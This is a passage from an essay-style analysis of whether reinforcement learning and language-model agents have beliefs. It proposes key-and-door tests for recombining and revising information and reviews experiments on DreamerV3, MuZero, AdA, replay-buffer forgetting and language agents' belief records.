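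Designers can also build in some reuse of information. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) make predicted reward depend only on a set of symbols within the latent state. Their agent can adapt to a new reward without more experience, but only if that reward is defined over the same symbols.

### Running the key-and-door test

If the agent carried the key through the door while exploring, the trip isn't new, even if it was never a training goal. Assessors therefore need a record of where the agent has been as well as a list of its goals. They can also separate learning from testing. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes 129 problems in which an agent explores an environment without any reward and then faces a challenge in a changed version of it.

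The agent could also get behind the door without combining any information. One training task rewarded it for picking up the key and the other for unlocking the door, so two habits, "take the key" and "use the key on the door", could produce most of the required behavior. To rule this out, the assessor can sometimes leave the door open. An agent that uses its information should then walk straight through, while one that follows habits will fetch the key first. The assessor can also put a second, different-looking key in the kitchen, one that never opened the door in training. Lampinen and colleagues met a similar problem in a test of factual reasoning. Their network did fairly well on withheld facts when it could guess them from similar cases, such as guessing that eagles have wings because other birds do. It did worse when the researchers reduced such clues.

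A harder version of the test removes the reward for picking up the key. The agent only passes the key in the kitchen while fetching a lamp, and it learns to pick things up by handling other objects. This version requires both abilities, since the agent must combine a location it never needed before with what it learned at the door.

If the agent fails, its planner may be the cause. Nam and colleagues' results show that prediction accuracy and planning success can move in opposite directions. On a new route between two rooms, DriftWorld's prediction error fell to about 1% of its level on the original task, yet its planning success dropped from 90% to 73.3%. In a task with a cube, a predictor that received the true state made one-step errors about 14 times larger than on the original task, but its success rate rose from 30% to 95.3%, probably because many different paths led to the goal.

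An assessor can separate failures of the world model from failures of the planner by checking what the model predicts will happen if the agent takes the kitchen key to the door, and by replacing the model with a perfect simulator. If the planner fails even with the simulator, its failure with the learned model is weak evidence about what the model contains. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) proposes a further division, with separate tests for new combinations of actions and new combinations of things seen.

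Suppose the model correctly predicts that the kitchen key will open the door, but the agent never fetches it. The agent still has the information in some sense, and a person can also believe two things without putting them together, so a single lapse shouldn't count for much. But if the agent never combines separately learned information for any new goal, even when the plan is short and the planner works well with a simulator, it lacks the recombination that Starzak and Newen ask for.

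## Testing whether the agent revises its information on new evidence

If someone moves the key from the kitchen to the bedroom, an agent that can combine its information will still plan a useless trip to the kitchen unless it corrects what it has stored. Starzak and Newen's third condition requires the agent to register new evidence, connect it with the right object or situation, and adjust its states.

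Reinforcement learning agents can revise their information at three speeds. Within an episode (a single run of a task), each observation changes the latent state. Over a few episodes, an agent can adapt by carrying a memory from one to the next, without changing its weights. Over many rounds of training, the weights themselves change. Engineers often freeze the weights when they deploy a trained agent, which stops only the slowest kind of revision.

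| Speed | What changes | What erases the change | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an episode | Latent state | The end of the episode | Continues |
| Over a few episodes | A memory that outlasts each episode | Clearing the memory | Continues, if training taught the agent to use such a memory |
| Over many rounds of training | Weights | Later training | Stops |

DreamerV3 with frozen weights can store in its latent state that the door ahead is closed today. But it can't make a lasting correction to its world model's predictions of what follows a left turn, because those predictions depend on the weights.

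### Within an episode

Return to the variant of the maze in which the food is equally likely to be on either side, and suppose that a cue that is right 80% of the time points left. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each arrangement by how likely the cue would be under that arrangement, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

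A second, independent cue of the same reliability also points left. The 0.80 is now the starting point:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

If the second cue had pointed right, the probability would have gone back to 0.5. An assessor can check for both changes and also play the agent a recording of the first cue. The recording adds no evidence, so an agent that moves to 0.94 after hearing it has counted the same evidence twice.

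The hidden state may also change between observations. The general rule then has two parts:

$$b_t(i) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t = i)\sum_j P(s_t = i \mid s_{t-1} = j, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(j)$$

The sum carries the old probabilities forward through the agent's last action, and the first factor reweights them by the new observation $o_t$. DreamerV3 also works in two steps. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes its dynamics predictor as supplying a prior distribution over codes, and its encoder as supplying the posterior after the observation. Dreamer's training doesn't guarantee that the information about the food in its latent state will change according to Bayes' rule, even though these terms come from Bayesian statistics.

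Networks can learn to track such probabilities without being trained to do so. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses two tasks based on an experiment with mice, in which an odour signals that a drop of liquid will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one task the drop always comes. In the other it doesn't come on 10% of trials, so the longer the wait, the more likely it is that no drop is coming. The researchers gave small recurrent networks only the sequence of odours, drops and moments with neither, and trained them by temporal-difference learning to predict future reward.

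They then tried to read from each network's activity the 25 probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. The readout reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 in the first task and 0.67 in the second, up from 0.38 and 0.41 before training. The timing of the activity is more telling, because networks that had experienced missing drops returned to their resting pattern soon after the last moment a drop could arrive, while every network that had never experienced a missing drop took longer. The networks in the second task had evidently learned to treat the absence of a drop as evidence.

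Accurate reward predictions alone would not have shown this, because networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, even though their activity carried noticeably less information about the probabilities. A readout also worked on some networks with random, untrained connections, although their activity didn't change over time as the probabilities did. An assessor should therefore track how a state responds as evidence comes in rather than rely on a single probe score. Even the trained networks are far from having beliefs, since they took no actions and used their information only to predict reward.

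An agent with frozen weights can still revise its information in this way, but it can't change how it weighs evidence. Suppose the cue in the maze starts pointing the right way only half the time. The correct probability then stays at 0.5 however many cues agree, but an agent that still treats the cue as 80% reliable will move to 0.80 after one cue and 0.94 after a second that agrees. To discover its mistake, it has to compare the cues with where the food turned out to be over several episodes.

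### Over a few episodes

An agent with fixed weights can learn across episodes if its policy takes its own history as an input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

where $C_t$, the context, can contain earlier observations, actions and rewards. To produce this ability, engineers usually train the network on a great many different tasks, so that it learns how to use its record of recent attempts. This is called meta-training.

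DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team gave an early large-scale demonstration in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules, for example that a yellow sphere and a black cube turn into a purple cube when they come close together. AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory between attempts but loses it before a new task. With its weights fixed, AdA experimented in tasks it had never seen, found a solution and improved on it within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

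AdA's training used a model-based algorithm that predicts rewards, values and action probabilities a few steps ahead, much as MuZero does. But AdA stores what it finds out about a new rule in its transformer's memory, not in the weights of that model. For an agent like this, the memory is a better place to look for revisable beliefs than the part its designers call the model.

More recently, in *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on hundreds of varied tasks and report clear gains on held-out tasks. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent whose memory also spans episodes. In mazes with rare rewards, it seemed to reuse what it had found on earlier explorations, and on unfamiliar families of robot tasks its success rate was up to about 40% higher than that of other methods.

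These results show that agents can fill gaps in their information, which isn't quite the same as correcting it. The rules of an AdA task stay the same across all attempts, so nothing AdA learns on the first attempt becomes false by the third. Run and Ding criticize the field in general on this point. They point out that an agent's record of the past can mislead it after a change, and can become useful again if the old conditions return. Tests on new tasks, or with longer histories, don't show whether an agent can tell which parts of its record still hold.

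An assessor could change a hidden rule after the third attempt without clearing AdA's memory, and count how many more attempts AdA makes before it stops trying the old combination. The assessor could then restore the first rule. If AdA had kept the old information, marked as belonging to a different situation, it should relearn the rule faster than it first learned it.

This kind of information lasts only as long as the memory does. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) proposes training the improvements into the weights so that the agent keeps them after the memory is gone. But a state can be a belief even if it doesn't last long. Someone with severe amnesia may know in the afternoon where they put their glasses and forget by evening.

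### Changing the weights

Lasting revision is easy to arrange in a table. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, describe an agent that keeps its probabilities about the present state apart from its probabilities about how the world works. For the second kind it counts what follows each action:

$$N(s,a,s') \leftarrow N(s,a,s') + 1$$

The agent keeps a count, $N(s,a,s')$, for action $a$ in state $s$ leading to state $s'$. Each time this happens, that count goes up by 1 and the others stay the same. When planning, the agent also considers how future observations would change these counts. In early trials of a simulated foraging task, it survived 8.2% longer on average than a version that didn't do this.

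An agent that learns by counting automatically records each observation under the right place and action, but it adapts slowly when outcomes change. If turning left has led to L nine times and then starts to lead to R, the agent needs nine more left turns before it assigns the two equal probability (ignoring any starting counts).

A neural network has the same trouble with old evidence, and because its predictions about different places share weights, correcting one can also make others worse. Engineers reduce this damage by storing a large amount of past experience in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it. After the environment changes, though, some of those samples no longer describe it correctly.

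van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of how well agents cope. (LoCA stands for "local change adaptation".) The environment has two places that give a reward, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

| Phase | Where training episodes start | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Best destination from most places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
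| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 | T1 |
| 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 | 1 | 2 | T2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 | T2 |

The agent isn't told that anything has changed. In the second phase it can discover that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it can't visit T2 or the space in between. To do well, it has to correct one piece of information, keep the rest, and work out that it should now go the other way when starting from places it hasn't seen for a long time. The design resembles placing an agent at L to discover the spoiled food, except that the agent keeps training at L for thousands of steps, during which it may forget the rest of the maze.

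In the original version, the researchers scored agents during the third phase. They paused learning at intervals, started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction of episodes, $f_i$, in which it reached T2 in time. The score adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that had already worked everything out in the second phase would score 0. A simple planner with a table did so in a small grid world, even when it learned slowly. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, MuZero's best score was 2,240 steps, against 7,300 for a model-free method. MuZero had made some use of what it learned near T1, but it still needed practice elsewhere.

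Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that practice in the third phase makes the results hard to interpret, because almost any agent can improve once it can visit the whole environment again. In their version, an agent counts as adaptive only if its average return comes close to the best possible in both of the first two phases, with test episodes starting anywhere. They tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a related agent that plans at the moment of acting, on a task where the agent had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets using only images. Both agents did well in the first phase and failed in the second.

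The predictions of DreamerV2's world model explain much of the failure. When the researchers didn't clear the replay buffer, the model kept overestimating the reward at T1 because old samples in the buffer contradicted the new ones. When they emptied the buffer at the start of the second phase, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicted rewards accurately elsewhere, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

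MuZero seems to fail partly for another reason. It trains its value network on stored targets from earlier searches. In the second phase it computes new targets only inside the zone, so the stored targets for the rest of the environment still reflect a reward of 4. MuZero's information about T1 may therefore be correct while the values that depend on it are out of date.

Wan and colleagues also compared three simple agents that stored their models in tables. All three learned equally well in the first phase, but only the first adapted to the change. The second updated only the value of its current location. The third predicted two steps ahead, so its predictions assumed that it would keep following its old policy, a weakness it shares with the successor representation. Both wandered back and forth. A model-free agent that kept going to T1 for its reward of 1 earned more than either of them,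 so a higher score after a change doesn't prove that an agent has revised anything.

### Forgetting selectively

If stale samples mislead an agent and an empty buffer makes it forget, the obvious remedy is to delete only the samples that new evidence has replaced. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, did this by training a network $f_\theta$ to place situations close together if one action leads from one to the other. A stored situation $s_i$ counts as a neighbour of the new one, $s$, if

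$$\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(s_i) \rVert_2 < D_{\text{local}}$$

where $D_{\text{local}}$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. When a neighbourhood is full, the oldest sample in it makes way for the new one. For DreamerV2 and PlaNet, the researchers kept the old sequences of images but stopped using the outdated rewards in them for training.

Both agents then passed the local-change test. With selective forgetting, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With an ordinary large buffer, it predicted about 2.5, halfway between the old and new rewards, a value that was never correct. With a small buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore, and goals in the main arm task were about 25 actions away. They note that if the layout changed, the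 agent would have to relearn which situations are neighbours.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) made the sorting more explicit. Its version of Dreamer divides the environment into regions and predicts the reward in each with a separate part of its network. When a reward doesn't match the prediction, the agent identifies the region, deletes the old samples for it, and retrains only the part that predicts that region's reward. It adapted faster than agents with local forgetting, even when rewards were noisy and the ground around T1 became slippery.

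This looks very much like applying new evidence to the part of the world it concerns. However, the agent defines its regions by grouping situations with similar rewards, so the regions reflect what it has been pursuing. Two different rooms with no reward would fall in the same region. This version of Dreamer also freezes the rest of its world model after the change, so it can't have learned to predict the slipping. Its success there shows that it revised its information about reward, not about where its actions lead.

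Changes in how things move are closer to the kind of fact that the arrows in the maze record. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled the gravity acting on a simulated walking robot, or halved the strength of its motors, and let a DreamerV3 agent detect the change from its own prediction errors. The detector keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here $z_t$ measures how far the current error is above its recent average, in standard deviations. The detector reports a change when the total exceeds 8, so five consecutive errors of 2.5 standard deviations would trigger it, while a single moderate error would fade from the total. The agent then discards all but its newest 10,000 samples. In the gravity test, the detector responded within 200 to 1,000 frames and gave no false alarms beforehand.

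In the main comparisons, Yang triggered the forgetting at the known moment of the change. Once the agents had settled, those that forgot averaged returns of 459 under double gravity and 467 with weak motors, compared with 256 and 173 for agents that kept all their experience. After a milder increase in gravity, much of the old experience was still accurate, and agents that kept it recovered to returns of about 900, while those that forgot it reached only about 716.

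*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) also tested changes that come and go. The table gives DreamerV3's average return after each change.

| Change to the walking robot | Keeps all samples | Keeps the newest 10,000 | Keeps a varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors weaken permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
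| One motor fails permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting old samples works when the old conditions never return, but does harm when they do. Giving less weight to samples that the current model predicts badly did no better than keeping everything. TD-MPC2 also did worse under alternating conditions when it kept only recent samples, but it gained little from deleting old samples after permanent damage.

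### Does new information reach the right object?

People who drive in both summer and winter remember how a car behaves with and without ice on the road, and they know which information applies. None of the deletion rules gives an agent this ability, because they select samples by age, place or reward, and the agent can't reuse a deleted sample if it becomes relevant again. Memory-based agents might have this ability, since their record can include both the old conditions and the signs that went with them, but they would need to be tested in a task where old conditions return.

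Sorting samples by place can also leave the agent with outdated information about an object that has moved. When an agent with local forgetting sees the key in the bedroom, it replaces its old samples of the bedroom. Its old samples of the kitchen, with the key on the table, stay in the buffer until the agent goes back there. A model trained on both could easily predict a key in each room. To avoid this, the agent has to recognize that it saw the same key both times and infer that the key is no longer in the kitchen.

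To test whether an agent revises its information, an assessor can use a house that has only ever contained one key. The agent first learns that the key and a lamp are in the kitchen. It then sees the key in the bedroom and returns to the hall without passing the kitchen. If it has revised its information about the key, its model should predict that the kitchen contains the lamp but not the key, and the agent should go to the bedroom when it needs the key. A model that predicts a key in both rooms has added the new information without removing what conflicts with it. A model that predicts neither the key nor the lamp in the kitchen has wrongly removed its information about the lamp as well.

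Starzak and Newen require only minimal ways of handling evidence, so an agent doesn't have to keep everything it stores consistent. People don't either, and someone who knows that a friend has moved may still address a letter to the old flat. An occasional inconsistency like this shouldn't count against an agent, but DreamerV2's failure was more serious because its prediction for T1 stayed wrong through hundreds of thousands of steps in which it could repeatedly observe the correct reward.

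The assessor should run the key test within one episode, then across episodes with the weights frozen, and then after further training, because an agent can pass on one timescale and fail on another. An agent that passes only within an episode can revise its information about where things are now, but what it has learned about the results of its actions stays fixed until training resumes.

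## Applying the tests to language-model agents with world models

An assessor has to decode a vector of numbers to find out where an agent like DreamerV3 represents the key as being. An agent built on a language model can write down that the key is in the bedroom and reread it later. The sentence is much easier to inspect than the vector, but the assessor still has to check whether it affects what the agent does.

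### When such an agent is model-based

A language model predicts how a text continues. To turn one into an agent, engineers describe a situation to it, carry out the action it writes, and add the result to the text. The agent is model-based if, before it acts, it uses a model to predict what an action would lead to. This model may be a separate program or the language model itself.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining language models with model-based reinforcement learning. In one, an agent plans using a language model with fixed weights as its world model. In the other, feedback from acting in the world trains the language model to predict better.

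Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained an agent in the second way for search and mathematics tasks. Before each action, it writes a short forecast of what will happen and the chance that its plan will succeed. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers, for forecasting events that do occur, and for stating accurate chances:

$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2$$

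Here $q$ is the stated chance, and $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A stated chance of 90% earns 0.99 after a success and −0.81 after a failure. Only the forecast of events is a good candidate for belief, since the stated chance works more like a value estimate. Zhang and colleagues also found that when they taught the format only in the last stages of training, the agent wrote plausible forecasts that predicted little. A written forecast is therefore weak evidence that an agent can predict.

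*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a language model first for predicting the next state and then for completing tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the success rate was 87.9% with this method and 81.0% when the model was rewarded only for completing tasks. But the method doesn't require the agent to predict anything before it acts. Like Dreamer, the agent may benefit from its predictions only through training.

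An agent that is given a predictor may not use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models still consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average when they had access to it. Newer models may do better, but an assessor should check an agent's log before calling the agent model-based.

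### A written record of the world

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models a record of their surroundings to consult. They programmed the record by hand for each game and left the models' weights unchanged, so the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. It can show how a language model uses such a record, but not whether an agent would learn to keep one.

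In ALFWorld, the record lists every place that could hold something, such as a drawer or the fridge, along with whether it is open, whether the agent has searched it, and what the agent saw there. For each object the agent has seen, the record gives its type, its location, and whether the agent has cleaned, heated or cooled it. The record also includes the goal, the agent's location and what the agent is carrying.

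The record uses probabilities only for the location of the object the task requires. It begins by spreading the probability evenly over the places where the game could have put the object. If the agent searches place $r$ and doesn't find the object, the probability for $r$ drops to 0 and the others grow in proportion:

$$b_{t+1}(r') = \frac{b_t(r')}{1 - b_t(r)} \quad \text{for } r' \neq r$$

If a mug could be in any of five cabinets, each starts with a probability of 0.2. After the agent finds the first one empty, the probability for each of the other four rises to 0.25. Once the agent sees the mug, its location gets a probability of 1.

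The agent can query where an object is or what a place contains without using a step. A separate program, WALL-E, checks each action the agent proposes and reports why an impossible one would fail. WALL-E is the only part that makes predictions about actions, and it predicts only whether they are possible. The agent is therefore model-based in a very limited sense.

Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in ALFWorld and two other text games, ScienceWorld and BabyAI. In ScienceWorld, the agent does elementary science experiments in a ten-room house, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid, seeing only part of it at a time. All the agents did better with the record and WALL-E than with neither. The strongest model, Sonnet 4.6, had little room to improve in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but it improved substantially in BabyAI.

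To find out whether the gain came from representing uncertainty, the researchers also tried a record that stored only what the agent had seen. Agents consistently did better with the full record, but some of that advantage may come from the game's rules about where objects can be, which the full record also included. In one run, an agent without the record used up all its steps searching for an egg, partly in places where the game never puts eggs. With the record, it received a list of possible places and found the egg in the garbage can.

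Another comparison avoids this problem. The researchers made some locations more likely than others and compared a record that gave the probabilities with one that listed the same locations in random order. Agents ended with similar scores using either record, but reached them sooner with the probabilities. The language models evidently used the numbers to decide where to look first.

The record has structure by design. It stores an object's type, location and condition separately, and the same drawer can appear in the entries for many objects.

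The agent can also revise it within an episode, but only in ways its designers planned for. For example, if someone moves the mug after the agent has seen it, all the probability is still on the old location. When the agent finds that place empty, the rule above divides zero by zero.

Decoupling is less complete. The record contains facts rather than recommended actions, but it stores probabilities only for objects named in the goal. This matters little in ALFWorld, where the program can work out the possible locations of any other object when the agent queries it. In BabyAI, the record gives only the last known location of objects outside the task. If the goal changed to a ball that the agent had never seen, the record would contain no estimate of its location.

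Recombination depends on the language model. The record can include the facts that the key is in a drawer and that the drawer is closed, but the language model has to infer that it must open the drawer first. Kumar and colleagues kept the goal fixed within each episode, so their results don't show whether an agent can use old entries for a new goal. An assessor could test this by changing the goal partway through an episode. They could also change the mug's recorded location from the drawer to the fridge, and check whether the agent goes to the fridge both when it has to clean the mug and when it has to heat it.

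Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to write a record. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write claims about the world, labelled from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another to act on them. The labels became more reliable as evidence came in, and their error score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. This agent isn't model-based, because neither model predicts the results of possible actions. But it shows that a learned record may depend on a goal, since the model that writes the claims is given the goal and part of its reward depends on the task succeeding.

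### Comparing belief with action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a language model acts on the information it has. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. It had no separate predictor, so it is at most a borderline case of a model-based agent. Researchers could apply the same method to agents that clearly qualify.

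The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, both before it reasoned and just before it acted. They combined these readings into a probability for each of the 142 possible states. They also asked the model questions about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to its left, but left the answers out of the main measure because a question might bring out information the model hadn't used when it chose its move.

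They then estimated how much the model valued each state by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gave up by not choosing the best move for its estimated belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the estimated belief, $g$ is the estimated value of a state, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the estimated belief assigns a probability of 0.8 to one square and 0.2 to another. Moving right leads to a state with value 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, for an average of 1.6. Moving up leads to a state with value 1 from either square. If the model moves up, the gap is $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$.

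| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, all 3,194 decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Average gap, 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Probe names the exact square (states not used to train it) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one square off (states not used to train it) | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The gap measures how much value the model lost on average, not how often it acted against its estimated belief. Okcu and colleagues don't report that frequency. But the gap remained when every probe was right, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain all of it.

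The smaller gap after reasoning may mean that the model's moves fitted its information better. But the probes' readings also became less precise. Averaging over more possible states tends to make the four moves look more alike, which could shrink the gap even if the moves fitted no better. The estimated values are also rough, predicting 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

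In the three clearest cases of acting against belief, the model chose to move into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

The gap, unlike a probe score or a correct answer, tests whether the agent's choice makes sense given its information. It can therefore reveal information that the agent has but ignores. But a small gap doesn't prove that the agent uses the information, because a habit might produce the same move, so an assessor also has to alter the information.

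Okcu and colleagues edited the model's internal activity to change its choice of move, not its information about the grid. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activity in a short stretch at the end of the reasoning with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. A more direct test of belief would change the feature that represents having the key and check whether the model goes back to fetch it.

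### Standards made for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model. They look for an internal feature that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. Like Starzak and Newen, they treat each requirement as a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the feature should be mostly right about facts that the model can be expected to have learned.
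- Coherence: it should give consistent answers when someone rewords, negates or joins sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in a way appropriate for belief, to produce its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy and coherence are each too weak alone. In earlier work, they tested probes that had seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the test included sentences with "not". They had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

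| Herrmann and Levinstein | Closest of the four questions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | Starzak and Newen ask whether an agent can correct its information, not whether most of it is true |
| Coherence | Structured and recombinable | It concerns logical relations between sentences, not objects and their properties |
| Uniformity | None | It is partly for the benefit of the person reading the model |
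| Use | Decoupled and recombinable | It doesn't require the same state to serve different goals |
| No requirement | Revisable | They leave change over time open until researchers have better ways to measure it |

Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement is the closest match to the decoupling test. They point out that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would behave differently. But a feature that served only one aim could still meet their requirement, so an assessor should also change the agent's goal.

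Uniformity is the least convincing condition for belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. An agent could store facts about cities and numbers in different ways and still use both kinds well. Coherence is a useful extra test for agents that write sentences, but it would be hard to apply to DreamerV3, which has no sentences to negate.

### Do language agents already have beliefs?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories, some existing language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a file of sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. It uses a language model to plan each day from this file and can change the plan as things happen.

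Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with Fodor's demanding theory, on which beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and largely follow the patterns of everyday psychology. The sentences in the file have meanings and influence what the agent does, and its behaviour makes sense in light of them. For instance, an agent with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if the agents meet Fodor's conditions, they should also count as having beliefs and desires on theories that require only the right dispositions or behaviour that we can interpret as rational. The exception is a view like Schwitzgebel's, which includes conscious experience among the dispositions.

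The argument doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs on their own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are better candidates for having beliefs, because their files contain structured sentences and their dispositions are more regular. They don't describe the Smallville agents as consulting a predictor of outcomes, but the argument applies equally well to Kumar and colleagues' agents, whose record serves much the same purpose as the file.

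The weak point is the claim that the agents follow the patterns of everyday psychology. Whether they do depends on how the language model uses the sentences, and one successful party is limited evidence. A person who knows there is a wall ahead and wants to get past it normally goes around it, but gpt-oss-20b sometimes walked into a wall that it could correctly report.

Critics also object that a language model's outputs may not reflect stable internal states. The model may give different answers to different users or to different wordings of a question, and it may only be producing text that statistically fits its input. List (2025) replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system trained only to predict text could still develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. List takes this argument from Levinstein and Herrmann and quotes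 their view that whether AI systems have such states is "largely an empirical matter".

This reply answers anyone who rules out belief just because of how language models are trained, but it doesn't show that any particular model has beliefs. The objection also changes for an agent with a written record. The record can stay the same between runs, but the language model's use of it may be unstable.

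One of Okcu and colleagues' experiments suggests that this instability can be considerable. They added a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second-choice move was correct but gave no information about the grid. This changed the model's preferred move every time it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases. People also sometimes defer to confident assertions, but if one unsupported sentence can so often override what a model has worked out about the grid, that information has only a weak influence on its actions. An assessor could measure this influence in an agent with a record by rewording the task or adding irrelevant sentences, then counting how often the agent still goes to the key's recorded location.

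## Deciding whether passing the tests is enough

Suppose an agent passes every test. When the key moves, the agent corrects that one fact, keeps the others, and uses them all to reach a goal it never trained for. On Starzak and Newen's account, the agent has beliefs. But some philosophers could accept every result and still disagree, because they think belief requires something the tests don't test for.

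### Predictions that nobody calls beliefs

When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts where your hand will be a moment later, uses the prediction to steer your hand, and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. Yet we don't say that you believe these predictions. Dung mentions such motor representations as states that a person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. An agent's world model also predicts the results of movements, so it may be no more belief-like than these motor representations.

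*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes what "subdoxastic" states lack that beliefs have. These states help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one example, people look at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. The patterns are identical except that the experimenter has shifted a section of one sideways. People see that section in front of or behind the rest, so their visual system must have registered the shift, but they can't say why they see depth.

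According to Stich, beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to support almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a rule of grammar would prove Chomsky wrong. A linguist who knows this and believes the rule can infer that Chomsky is wrong, but someone whose brain merely uses the rule to understand sentences can't, even if they also know what the rule would prove. Subdoxastic states are also isolated from incoming information. If someone you trust told you that the dots are shifted, you could come to believe it, but your visual system's own record of the shift probably wouldn't change.

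Showing that an agent's states take part in inference isn't enough to show that they are beliefs. Gilbert Harman argued that perception is inference and that only beliefs can take part in inference, so even the stimulation of the retina must count as belief. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in inference.

By this standard, MuZero's general information is fairly isolated. Suppose MuZero learns that a lamp in another room is on whenever turning left in the maze leads to L. A person who knew the maze could infer that the lamp was on. MuZero could infer this only if its latent state also contained the maze's layout, because it can use the information in its weights only by simulating moves. Nobody can simply tell MuZero where a left turn leads, either.

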